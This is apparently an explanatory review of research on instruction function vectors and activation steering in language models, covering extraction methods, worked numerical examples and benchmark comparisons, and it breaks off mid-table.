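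In the best models, instruction function vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. Single-token activations from a few heads therefore hold much of what a written instruction conveys. This surprised Davidson and colleagues, since people can word the same instruction in so many ways. The written instructions still worked better than the vectors, with scores of 83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 85% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

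Demonstration function vectors scored higher than instruction function vectors, but the two were tested on different prompts. The prompts for demonstration vectors contained ten examples with shuffled answers, the same kind of prompt the researchers had used to choose the demonstration heads. The prompts for instruction vectors contained no instruction, whereas those used to choose the instruction heads contained an irrelevant one. The gap between the scores is therefore weak evidence of which representation is stronger. When the researchers swapped the tests, both kinds of vector did worse, and the instruction vectors' scores fell further.

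### Mostly different heads

The top 20 attention heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations shared only 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt engage mostly different mechanisms.

The overlap is small but well above chance. The 3B models have 672 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.6 heads on average. In the 8B models, which have 1,024 heads, they would share 0.4. Both observed overlaps are at least ten times larger, although it would be fairer to draw the random sets only from the layers where such heads are common.

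The cutoff at 20 heads also suits demonstrations better than instructions. In the four main models, the top 20 demonstration heads had an average causal effect 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the top 20 instruction heads. Davidson and colleagues infer that the model spreads inference from instructions over more heads. If many heads have similar scores, small errors can determine which ones reach the top 20 and so reduce the measured overlap. This probably isn't the main reason for the low overlap, because the top instruction heads changed little between short and long instructions.

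Instructions and demonstrations could use different heads and still produce the same representation, because the heads' outputs could add up to the same vector in the residual stream. Davidson and colleagues compared the outputs of the heads that appear on both lists. Short and long instructions gave more similar outputs than instructions and demonstrations did, but the outputs for instructions and demonstrations became more alike in later layers. The two representations may partly converge as the model gets closer to an answer.

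### Mixing heads and activations

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, choosing heads with one kind of prompt (instructions or demonstrations) and averaging those heads' outputs on the other. All of these did worse than the ordinary vectors. Accuracy mostly fell less when the heads were chosen with instructions and their outputs averaged on demonstrations than in the reverse case. The researchers take this as evidence that learning from demonstrations is more basic to language models, and that instruction-following relies on heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations.

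They support this reading with the causal indirect effects of each set of heads on each kind of prompt. The table gives these effects in percentage points of probability. The percentages in brackets, calculated from the published values, compare the effect of each set of heads chosen for a different kind of prompt with the effect of the set chosen for the kind being tested.

| Model | Demonstration prompts: own heads | Demonstration prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: own heads | Instruction prompts: demonstration heads |
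|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 (21%) | 0.36 | 0.18 (50%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 (16%) | 0.72 | 0.27 (37%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 (23%) | 0.28 | 0.10 (33%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 (25%) | 0.67 | 0.19 (28%) |

Davidson and colleagues say that the instruction heads do more for demonstrations than the demonstration heads do for instructions. This is true in absolute terms, but leading heads generally have larger effects on demonstration prompts. When each effect is compared with that of the heads chosen for the same kind of prompt, the demonstration heads do more for instructions than the instruction heads do for demonstrations in all four models. Davidson and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the median effect over all heads is higher for instructions. But those medians are around a millionth of a probability unit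 and don't measure the effects of the leading heads.

The accuracy results may also have a simpler explanation, which is that activations from ten correct examples carry a stronger signal than activations from one sentence, whichever heads supply them. So the asymmetry is real, but it isn't good evidence about which mechanism is more basic.

### Does adding both vectors help?

If the instruction vector and the example vector held the same information, adding both should help no more than strengthening one. Davidson and colleagues added both at the same layer, and accuracy was higher than with either alone in every main model except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In that model, the layer a third of the way up seems to have been a poor place to add a vector.

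As a control, the researchers added the same vector twice. For some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding both vectors, and occasionally better, so some of the gain comes from a larger added vector rather than from extra information. The control came close less often when they swapped the tests or used the best layer for each model, so the two vectors probably complement each other to some extent.

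The control only roughly matches the combined vector in strength. Doubling one vector makes it twice as long, while adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a sum 1.41 times as long as either one. The extra length could improve or damage the answer. Comparing the two at the same length, over a range of lengths, would better separate the effect of length from the effect of direction.

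### Which stages of post-training matter?

Instruction function vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models. To find out which stage of training was responsible, Davidson and colleagues compared the base version of OLMo-2 7B with the versions produced by supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning. Demonstration vectors worked in all four. Instruction vectors were weakest in the base model and improved after both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, but reinforcement learning made little difference.

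The base model could already follow the instructions. Its average accuracy with the five best written instructions was 82%, compared with 83% or 84% for the later versions. Post-training hardly changed how well the model followed instructions on these tasks, but it made the instructions much easier to capture in a vector. So even when a model can follow an instruction, this method may not extract a useful library entry from it.

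The reason is unclear. In base models, the heads used only for instructions lie several layers deeper than those used only for demonstrations, and post-training brings them to almost the same depth. This may make adding the vector a third of the way through the model more effective. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer for the instruction vector was 15 of 32, but the standard test used layer 11. Post-training did not increase the number of heads that the two kinds of prompt share, so it doesn't seem to teach the model to treat instructions like demonstrations. Instruction vectors from post-trained models improved the performance of several base models, so a base model can act on such a vector even when extraction from its own activations works poorly.

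The benefit varies between model families. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared function vectors in base and instruction-tuned models on 12 tasks and found that tuning raised accuracy by an average of 21 points in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral. In Llama, the gain was 42 points for giving a word's first letter but only 5 for translating English into Spanish.

### Shared representations the method could miss

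Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation. They examined only attention heads at the last token, and kept only those with the largest individual effects on the output. A shared representation could be in an MLP, at an earlier token, or spread across many heads with small effects.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* describes a candidate for a shared representation. Its method multiplies each head's output by the matrix that turns activations into token scores and checks which words score highest, instead of ranking heads by their effects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 gives "cities" for both the instruction "The capital city of Japan is" and the examples "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of such heads were the same for instructions and examples.

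They then patched these heads' average outputs into prompts that named only the subject, such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but outputs from prompts about Japan's currency did not help the model name the capital. The patch recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

This is decent evidence of something shared, but the 73% is not directly comparable with the 4 heads out of 20 in the same model. A head counted if, in at least 10% of prompts, one or more of its top ten words appeared on a list of words describing the task. This criterion is loose, and the researchers chose the lists. Many of their "instructions" are also unfinished sentences like "The antonym of push is", which are less like commands than the prompts Davidson and colleagues used. Both findings could still be true, because the model might represent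 the task in a shared form in some heads while different heads contribute most to the answer for each kind of prompt.

The shared heads may also explain why two prompts for the same task can give different results. Their outputs were larger on average when the model answered correctly, so a poor prompt may produce the right representation too weakly. Examples can also fit more than one task. In one test, the model had to pick the even number from each pair. It scored 94% when the examples fitted only that rule, and 0% when they also fitted "pick the first number". Some differences between the representations from instructions and from examples may therefore arise because the prompts convey different tasks.

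### Two formats for the same examples

Two prompts can produce different representations of the same task even when both consist of examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. It covered seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular.

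Their steering tests show that the vectors also stored the language and format of the questions they came from. The test prompts gave examples of antonyms, then examples of English–French translation, and ended with a word such as "salty". In Llama 3.1 70B, the antonym vector from English open-ended questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions favoured French antonyms. The vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, because the answers to those questions looked like "(d)".

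Nearly perpendicular vectors may still share a component. A function vector is a sum of average attention head outputs, without the subtraction that defines an instruction vector, so it includes whatever the heads output for the prompt's format. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part and a task part, different parts are perpendicular to each other, and the format part accounts for 90% of the squared length. Two tasks in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while the same task in two formats has a similarity of 0.1, even though its task part is identical in both. This is close to the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, where vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90. Subtracting the average vector for each format would show whether the task parts match.

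Opiełka and colleagues tried another way to remove the effect of format. They selected heads whose outputs were similar for prompts involving the same relation, whatever their format, and summed those outputs into "concept vectors". In each of the four models, the top five concept-vector heads and the top five function-vector heads did not overlap. The antonym concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 percentage points when extracted from English, French and multiple-choice questions respectively. Its effect was more consistent than the function vector's, but concept vectors generally produced smaller gains.

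A vector that represents antonyms regardless of format may be less useful as a library entry than it seems. The test prompts already contained examples of antonyms, so the vector only had to strengthen one of two tasks the model could already infer. In prompts without any examples, concept vectors had almost no effect.

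## How is an instruction vector extracted and added back?

An instruction vector, unlike a function vector, is the difference between activations from two prompts that contain the same query, one with the instruction and one without. Subtracting them, a method called difference-in-means, cancels much of what the query and format contribute. Stolfo and colleagues extracted instruction vectors for constraints such as JSON, lowercase and answering in German, and added them to four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

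### From pairs of prompts to a vector

The method needs each query with and without the instruction, but IFEval prompts already contain their instructions. Stolfo and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove them, then to write each format instruction into each resulting base query. They dropped combinations that appear in the test, which left about 450 prompts per instruction.

Extraction and steering then take five steps:

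1. Run the model on a base query and on the same query with the instruction. At one layer, save the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. Call these activations $x_i$ and $x_i^+$.
2. Average the differences over all $N$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^+ - x_i)$$

3. Divide $v$ by its length to get a vector of length 1, $u = v/\lVert v \rVert$.
4. Measure how far the activations with the instruction extend along $u$ on average. This is the target value:

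$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^+ \cdot u$$

5. In a new run, take the activation $x$ at the same layer, compute $c = z - x \cdot u$, and replace $x$ with $x + cu$. Do this at every token position.

In instruction-tuned models, the last token of the prompt is a marker that opens the assistant's turn. In step 5, "every token position" includes each token of the answer as the model generates it. Stolfo and colleagues included the answer because models tend to drift away from instructions in long answers.

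The researchers didn't check whether the model would have obeyed the instruction in each prompt they used for extraction. They acknowledge that prompts where it would have failed may weaken the vector.

### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and we have two pairs of prompts. Adding the instruction moves the first activation from (1, 2) to (4, 6) and the second from (0, 1) to (3, 5). Both differences are (3, 4), so $v = (3, 4)$. Its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and dividing $v$ by 5 gives $u = (0.6, 0.8)$.

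The activations with the instruction have components $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 6 = 7.2$ and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 5 = 5.8$ along $u$. The target $z$ is their average, 6.5.

Now the model processes a prompt without the instruction, and its activation is (2, 1). This extends $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$ along $u$, so $c = 6.5 - 2 = 4.5$. The steered activation is

$$(2, 1) + 4.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.7, 4.6)$$

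which extends exactly 6.5 along $u$. In the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), the activation had a value of 1 before steering and still has a value of 1 afterwards. Whatever the model represents about the query in that direction stays intact.

If the activation had been (5, 6), it would already have extended 7.8 along $u$, so $c$ would have been −1.3 and steering would have weakened the instruction slightly. We can see why by rearranging the formula:

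$$x + (z - x \cdot u)\,u = \big(x - (x \cdot u)\,u\big) + z\,u$$

The method replaces the activation's component along $u$ with $z$. This prevents steering from overshooting when the model already represents the instruction. However, it also gives all positions the same value along $u$, so if the model uses that direction to distinguish words, later layers lose that distinction. The target $z$ comes from the ends of prompts, so it may not suit a word in the middle of an answer.

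Real differences vary from query to query. If they had been (5, 3) and (1, 5), the average would still be (3, 4), but a vector from either pair alone would partly reflect its query. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an earlier method, Activation Addition, which uses a single pair, so its vector can partly reflect the query too.

Researchers also combine these differences in other ways. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares five methods of building a vector for instructions such as answering in an emoji-heavy style. One method subtracts the average from the differences and takes their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. In the example, subtracting the average leaves (2, −1) and (−2, 1), so this method would find the direction that reflects the queries and miss most of what the pairs share. The study adds its vectors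 only while the model writes the answer, and can add a vector at a different layer from the one it was extracted from.

### Choosing the layer

The formulas don't determine which layer to use, so Stolfo and colleagues tried a range of layers for each instruction and model. They measured accuracy on a small validation set, with 8 prompts per format instruction, and used GPT-2, a small older model, to compute the perplexity of each steered answer.

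Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 2.5 means GPT-2 was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely ones. Low perplexity is usually a good sign, but text that repeats the same phrase also scores low, so the researchers ruled out any layer at which even one answer scored below 2.5. From the remaining layers they picked the most accurate, or the earliest if several tied. If no layer beat the unsteered model, they didn't steer for that instruction.

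The chosen layer varied widely. In Phi-3 Mini, when the prompt did not contain the instruction, the chosen layer was 10 for avoiding commas, 18 for lowercase and 28 for capitals. When the prompt contained the instruction, the layer for lowercase was 30. With only 8 prompts, one answer changes the accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, so some of this variation is probably noise. Perplexity is also a limited check on quality, because fluent text can be false. One steered answer listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the original thirteen colonies.

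Some instructions had no usable layer. For instance, the vector for putting a title in double angle brackets sometimes made models repeat the bracket over and over. When the written instruction was absent, the procedure also found no usable layer for JSON in three of the four models, including Phi-3 Mini. This may be partly because the researchers cut validation answers off at 384 tokens to save time, and a JSON object without its closing brace isn't valid.

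### Which words does the vector promote?

The similarity measurements by Stolfo and colleagues give some indication of what the vector represents, which a layer's validation performance does not. Prompts with the same instruction had similar activations even when their queries differed. They also plotted the individual differences $x_i^+ - x_i$ at layer 20 of Phi-3 Mini using t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional map. The differences for JSON, lowercase, quotation marks, titles and avoiding commas each formed a distinct cluster, while those for ending with an exact phrase were scattered.

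The activation differences for the title instruction formed a clear cluster, but the title vector did not work at any layer of Phi-3 Mini. A tight cluster shows that an instruction changes the activations consistently, but adding the average change may still fail to produce the behaviour.

For a more direct look at the content, Stolfo and colleagues projected the vectors onto the model's vocabulary. They multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which normally turns the final activation into token scores:

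$$s = W_U\,u$$

The highest-scoring tokens in $s$ are the ones the vector would promote most if the model skipped its remaining layers. Researchers call this technique the logit lens. The table shows some results, apparently for Phi-3 Mini. The last column gives the layer that the procedure chose for steering that model without a written instruction.

| Instruction | Layer examined | Top tokens include | Layer chosen for steering |
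|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 18 | "[{", "json", "JSON" | none |
| Capitals | 28 | "PRO", "TH", "FOR", "AND" | 28 |
| Lowercase | 18 | "lower", "lowest", "russ" | 18 |
| German | 16 | "die", "im", "dies" | 16 |
| Hindi | 18 | "Indian", "raj", "India" | 22 |
| Urdu | 24 | "Islam", "Pakistan", "Pak" | 28 |

Stolfo and colleagues take these words as initial evidence that the vectors capture the right features. The words do relate to the instructions, but only the German and capitals vectors promote words that an answer following the instruction would contain. The lowercase vector promotes "lower", which describes the instruction but wouldn't appear in most lowercase answers. The Urdu vector promotes the names of a country and a religion, written in Latin letters, and an Urdu answer about Messi doesn't need to mention either. The same technique showed that vectors for avoiding a word often promote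 that word.

The word lists may be misleading, because most steering happens well before the last layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says the logit lens's main limitation is that it assumes activations in the middle of the model use the same coordinates as the output vocabulary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the technique measures only the direct effect on token scores and misses any effect through later layers. "Lower" may only be the word closest to a signal that later layers turn into lowercase letters.

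Evidence from other kinds of vectors is mixed. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors promote plausible answers to each query, which a fixed list of words can't explain. *Steerable but Not Decodable* likewise argues that function vectors work in ways the logit lens can't detect, and checks this with a "tuned lens" that corrects for differences between layers. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined steering vectors from fine-tuned models. When a model had been fine-tuned to behave safely, many of its vector's top tokens were words for caution in several languages, but the vectors for other tasks did not appear interpretable.

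*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In five models, a measure based on the logit lens correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well concepts could be steered, and at 0.63 to 0.92 with how well different layers worked. The study explains this by arguing that a good steering vector must give a high score to a target token, but an instruction to write in lowercase has no single target token. The lowercase vector promoted the wrong sort of word and was still among the most effective, while the JSON vector promoted the right tokens and had no usable layer. Two cases don't settle the matter, but for constraints, the words a vector promotes seem a poor guide to whether it will work.

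### The instruction or its associations?

"Pakistan" could be on the list because the logit lens translates the vector badly, or because the vector does contain something about Pakistan. Averaging over queries wouldn't remove that content, because averaging removes only what varies between queries, not what accompanies the instruction every time.

In the worked example, suppose the instruction is to answer in Urdu, the first coordinate represents writing in Urdu, and the second represents Pakistan as a subject. The vector (3, 4) then has a larger component for Pakistan than for writing in Urdu. More pairs would not separate the two, because the instruction would bring up both in every pair. Steering with this vector might make the model write in Urdu, mention Pakistan, or do both.

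Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, tested whether difference-in-means vectors are mixtures like this. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared biomedical questions and answers with general ones, and unsafe exchanges with safe ones. They matched each activation from one set to the most similar activation from the other and subtracted the two. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on these differences, and it used an average of 4 features to reconstruct each one. A feature should therefore capture something that many differences have in common.

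Next, they steered the models with each feature and with the ordinary difference-in-means vector. For each of 128 requests, GPT-5.4-nano named the most prominent concept that steering had added to the answer. They then compared these concepts across requests by the cosine similarity of their text embeddings. The biomedical difference-in-means vector scored between 0.14 and 0.21, depending on the model and layer, while the features they kept averaged 0.33 to 0.46. In Qwen, the difference-in-means vector added concepts as varied as immune signalling, mouse models and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic, while one feature mostly added medical treatments and another mostly added cell signalling.

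Part of this advantage comes from selection, since the researchers kept only features that language models had judged relevant and consistent. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen single differences accounted for some of the improvement, but in most settings not all of it. A mean difference can also represent something narrow instead of a broad mixture. At one layer of Qwen, the vector for unsafe text scored 0.50 and specifically represented cyberattacks. Other methods can give a different breakdown. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, gave features that were about as consistent but had different meanings.

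So a mean difference can contain several concepts that researchers can separate. However, we should expect a mixture when comparing biomedical and general texts, because they differ in subject, vocabulary and style. The prompts in an instruction pair share the same query and differ much less. The instruction's wording and associations could still contaminate the vector, and Hiramatsu and colleagues didn't test output constraints.

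One could test whether the Urdu instruction is separable from its associations by extracting a second vector from prompts that mention Urdu but ask for an answer in English, such as "My grandmother speaks Urdu. Please answer in English." Subtracting this vector from the original should weaken the associations. If the result still made the model write in Urdu but no longer promoted "Pakistan", the two would be separable. The most likely interpretation for now is that an instruction vector contains both the instruction and its associations, in proportions that depend on the instruction.

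### Building a vector from sparse-autoencoder features

If the problem is an unknown mixture, a developer could try to assemble the vector from known ingredients. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, did this with public sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on a model's ordinary activations. Such an autoencoder computes a long list of feature activations $a(x)$, most of them zero, and uses them to reconstruct the original activation:

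$$a(x) = \sigma(xW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad x \approx a(x)\,W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Row $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, written $d_j$, is the direction that feature $j$ adds to the activation. For Gemma 2 2B, He and colleagues used an autoencoder with about 65,000 features. A public database lists texts that activate each feature, so people can guess what it represents.

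To find the features for an instruction, the researchers wrote it in six ways, including Chinese, German and Japanese versions, so that they would not just pick up one phrasing. They built 800 pairs of inputs with and without it, and gave each feature a score for how often the instruction switched it on:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[a_j(x_i^+) > 0 \ \text{and}\ a_j(x_i) = 0\big]$$

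The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They then took the 15 features with the highest scores and added their directions to the activation, each multiplied by $\mu_j$, the feature's average strength when active:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{j \in \text{top 15}} \mu_j\, d_j$$

The experiments covered summarisation, including a keyword, and translation into three languages, using Llama 3.1 8B and the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models. Translation and summarisation are closer to task instructions than to constraints.

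The features are easier to interpret than a mean difference. For "Translate the sentence to French", one responds to text about translation and another to the word "French". Yet steering with a single feature never worked, even with one that seemed to represent translation. In Gemma 2 2B, results stayed near zero with fewer than 5 features, peaked at 15 and got worse as the number approached 30. The fourteenth and fifteenth features promoted words like "here" and "Below" and names from computer code. Removing them because they look irrelevant might make the vector worse, so interpreting a feature isn't enough to tell whether the vector needs it.

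GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. An answer passed the strict test if it fully followed the instruction, and the loose test if it at least contained keywords from the instruction. With 15 features, Gemma 2 2B reached about 25% strict and 70% loose accuracy on French translation. The strict accuracy is lower than the "over 30%" that He and colleagues claim across tasks, although Llama came close to that figure.

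He and colleagues also emphasise that loose accuracy was nearly as high as with written instructions, but their loose test is very lenient. One answer passed it by discussing the need to translate a text into French, though it translated nothing. The model had picked up the subject of translation but missed the request to translate, much as an Urdu vector might evoke Pakistan. Another answer, which failed both tests, just repeated the word "Translation".

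SAIF worked best in the last layer. Steering one layer earlier cut loose accuracy from 64% to 33%, and steering in layers before that mostly produced repetitive text. This suggests that the method works in a fairly shallow way. After the last layer, the model only has to turn the activation into token scores, and apart from a normalisation step

$$W_U(x + v) = W_U x + W_U v$$

so the vector $v$ raises the scores of the same tokens by the same amounts, whatever the input. It can favour French words, but it can't change how the model processes the sentence at that position.

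Stolfo et al. steered the same model towards German, Italian and Russian at layer 15 of 26, so a language instruction can take effect much earlier. He et al. may have struggled at earlier layers because they add 15 features at full strength, without checking how active those features already are.

SAIF's main benefit is that it lets a developer inspect the parts of a vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* says that steering with sparse autoencoders is harder to evaluate than other methods and has not shown a clear advantage in comparable settings.

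### Filtering the difference through a subspace

Another approach keeps the mean difference but removes the parts that other concepts share. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start with several classes of prompts, one for each concept. They measure how far the average activation of the target class $t$ lies from the mean of all the class averages, and call this displacement $\delta_t$. For each class $c$ they also compute a scatter matrix $S_c$, which records how far the activations of that class extend from the common mean in each direction. They then form

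$$A_t = S_t - r \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}} S_c$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of other classes and $r$ controls how strongly their scatter counts. The $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues span the directions in which the target class extends far and the others, on average, do not. These directions form the columns of a matrix $W_t$, and the steering vector is the part of the displacement that lies within them:

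$$v_t = W_t W_t^{\top} \delta_t$$

The subspace acts only as a filter, so the result is still a single vector.

The Urdu example shows what the filter can and can't do. Let the displacement be (3, 4), with every Urdu activation at that point. Suppose the other classes hardly vary in the first coordinate (writing in Urdu), but have a scatter of 25 in the second (Pakistan), because some of their prompts concern the country and others don't. With $r = 1$ and $k = 1$,

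$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & -9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is 15, and its eigenvector points along (2, 1). Projecting (3, 4) onto that direction gives (4, 2), which changes the Pakistan part from a third larger than the Urdu part to half its size.

If none of the other classes had varied in the second coordinate, the filter would have subtracted nothing and the vector would have stayed at (3, 4). The filter can reduce an association only if the other classes also contain it. For example, instructions about JSON, commas and capitals would not remove the association with Pakistan from the Urdu vector, so the developer would have to add prompts about Pakistan.

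To test the filter, Xenos and colleagues took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and introduced an irrelevant topic by drawing about 90% of the training examples from one group of topics. Without the filter, the steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. With the filter, it fell by 12%, to 0.543. Removing the topic direction directly, which requires knowing the topic, gave a score of 0.583. The unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, compared with 0.07 for the filtered vector.

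The method also outperformed six other steering methods on all four benchmarks in each of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for difference-in-means. Some of that gain comes from tuning $k$ and $r$ for each concept, but the method still scored 0.70 with fixed values. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher, at 1.03. The benchmarks cover topics, emotions, personality traits and truthfulness, so it is unclear how much the filter would help with constraints like lowercase, where the pairs already share a query.

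### Training a vector by gradient descent

The methods so far derive a vector from activations and only then find out whether it works. A developer can instead start from the desired output. The model's weights stay fixed, and an optimiser adjusts the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_L$, one for each layer, to make example answers more probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t};\, v_1, \dots, v_L) + \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert v_l \rVert^2$$

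The first term is larger when the model assigns lower probability to the example tokens $y_t$, and the second penalises large vectors. This method doesn't need matched prompts without the instruction, which helps when a behaviour has no obvious opposite. It can also find how several layers should work together.

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, used this approach to make Qwen3-4B-Base act as an assistant. A base model often continues a conversation by writing the user's next message too. The experiment trained one vector for each of the model's 36 layers, or about 92,000 numbers in total. Other runs used three vectors per layer, added at different points, for about 276,000 numbers. Training used 100 to 20,000 conversations and took between 15 minutes and about 3 hours on a consumer graphics card.

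Two of the 11 runs produced gibberish. The best came close to the official instruction-tuned model on 25 short tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the responses for following instructions, helpfulness, coherence and ending the turn correctly. Ending the turn remained the main weakness. With one of the better sets of vectors, trained on 1,250 conversations, the model typically completed six to eight exchanges before it began to invent the user's messages.

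The author concludes that base models already contain the representations that an assistant needs, and that post-training may mainly select and strengthen them. This is plausible because training so few numbers had such a large effect. But optimisation can also produce behaviour that a network never represented, such as the random token sequences in Subramani and colleagues' work. The author also built the evaluation, which was small, and says that its scores don't always match how the vectors seem to perform in use. It did not compare the trained vectors with a difference-in-means vector, so we can't tell how much the training helped.

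Trained vectors can be mixtures too. At three times their normal strength, the assistant vectors tended to make the model answer in Spanish, and beyond about four times, the model ended its turn immediately. After training on up to 5,000 conversations, the vectors were closest to the token "user", but after 20,000 they were closest to "assistant". The author computed the loss on both sides of the conversation, so the vectors had to help predict the user's messages as well as the assistant's. The author suspects that this made it harder for the model to learn when to stop.

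## Can a vector replace the written instruction, or only reinforce it?

A developer can use an instruction vector in place of the sentence "answer in lowercase", or keep the sentence in the prompt and add the vector in case the model ignores the written instruction. A library needs the first use to work, because if vectors only reinforce instructions already in the prompt, the developer still has to write every instruction.

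Stolfo and colleagues tested both uses on 163 prompts from IFEval. The prompts covered 12 format instructions, such as lowercase, bullet points and JSON, and also instructions to answer in a particular language. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and measured the results with IFEval's loose score.

### Compliance without the written instruction

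With no instruction in the prompt and no steering, the models complied about 10% of the time by accident, as when a short answer happens to contain no commas. Steering alone raised compliance to about 30%, while the written instruction alone raised it to between 60% and 90%. The vectors therefore provided between a quarter and two fifths of the improvement that the written instruction did.

That average combines instructions where steering worked well with others where the researchers didn't steer at all because no layer improved the model's validation score. This happened for four or five of the 12 format instructions in each model. For three instructions, no layer worked in any of the models: splitting the answer into labelled sections, ending with a given phrase, and choosing one of a few fixed replies such as "My answer is yes." Steering worked much better for instructions about capital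 letters. In Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B, steering alone produced lowercase or all-capitals answers more often than the written instruction did.

Written instructions have almost the opposite strengths. The models followed the one about fixed replies nearly perfectly, although its vector was useless. This is probably because the tasks require different information. A constant push in one direction can make a model use the capitalized form of every word throughout an answer, but replying "My answer is yes." requires an exact string. Attention heads can copy that string from a written instruction in the prompt, but not from a vector, which contains no words.

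A vector also can't supply an ability that the model lacks. Gemma 2 9B had a usable steering layer for 17 of 19 languages, but Gemma 2 2B had one for only 9. The larger model can probably write more of these languages well enough for steering to work.

### Does the answer get worse?

Stolfo and colleagues checked whether steered responses still addressed the request by having GPT-4o write up to five yes/no questions about each base query. For an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency, one question was whether the essay gives the political, social and economic context. GPT-4o then answered the questions for each response, and the quality score is the share answered "yes". GPT-4o didn't see the instruction, so responses got no credit for following it.

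Steering without the written instruction lowered quality slightly more than the written instruction did. When the instruction was also in the prompt, steering lowered quality a little in three of the four models. Stolfo and colleagues describe the loss of quality from steering as comparable to that from a written instruction. This comparison probably makes steering look better than it is, because the written instructions achieved much more compliance for a similar loss, and an answer that steering barely changes keeps its quality without following the instruction.

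Some steered answers were much worse than the averages suggest. When the researchers steered Phi-3 Mini to write in capitals, its story about a film villain turned into a numbered list that alternated between two sentences about her redemption. The quality score fell from 1 to 0.4, but the answer still passed the compliance check because every letter was a capital. Similarly, the check for labelled sections doesn't test whether the sections contain anything. Failures like these were more common in Phi-3 Mini and Mistral than in the Gemma models.

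### A test that requires both compliance and a good answer

The benchmark *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) required each answer to pass two tests, so that an answer full of repeated sentences would not count as a success. A program checked the constraint, and then Qwen3-8B judged whether the answer was coherent and adequately addressed the question.

They used five constraints: write in lowercase, use exactly one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, and end with the exact words "Hope this helps!" They sampled 100 of the benchmark's 1,014 questions for extracting vectors and 200 of another 1,014 for testing. Like Stolfo and colleagues, they recorded activations just before the answer began, with and without the instruction. They left the instruction out of the test prompts, except in the runs that measured the effect of the written instruction.

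The table compares the written instruction with the best steering method for each constraint and model. Most of the best results came from four methods that add a single vector to the residual stream. One uses the ordinary mean difference, two use principal components, and the fourth uses the weights of a linear probe.

| Constraint | Qwen3-8B: steered | Qwen3-8B: written | Llama-3.1-8B: steered | Llama-3.1-8B: written | Gemma 2 9B: steered | Gemma 2 9B: written |
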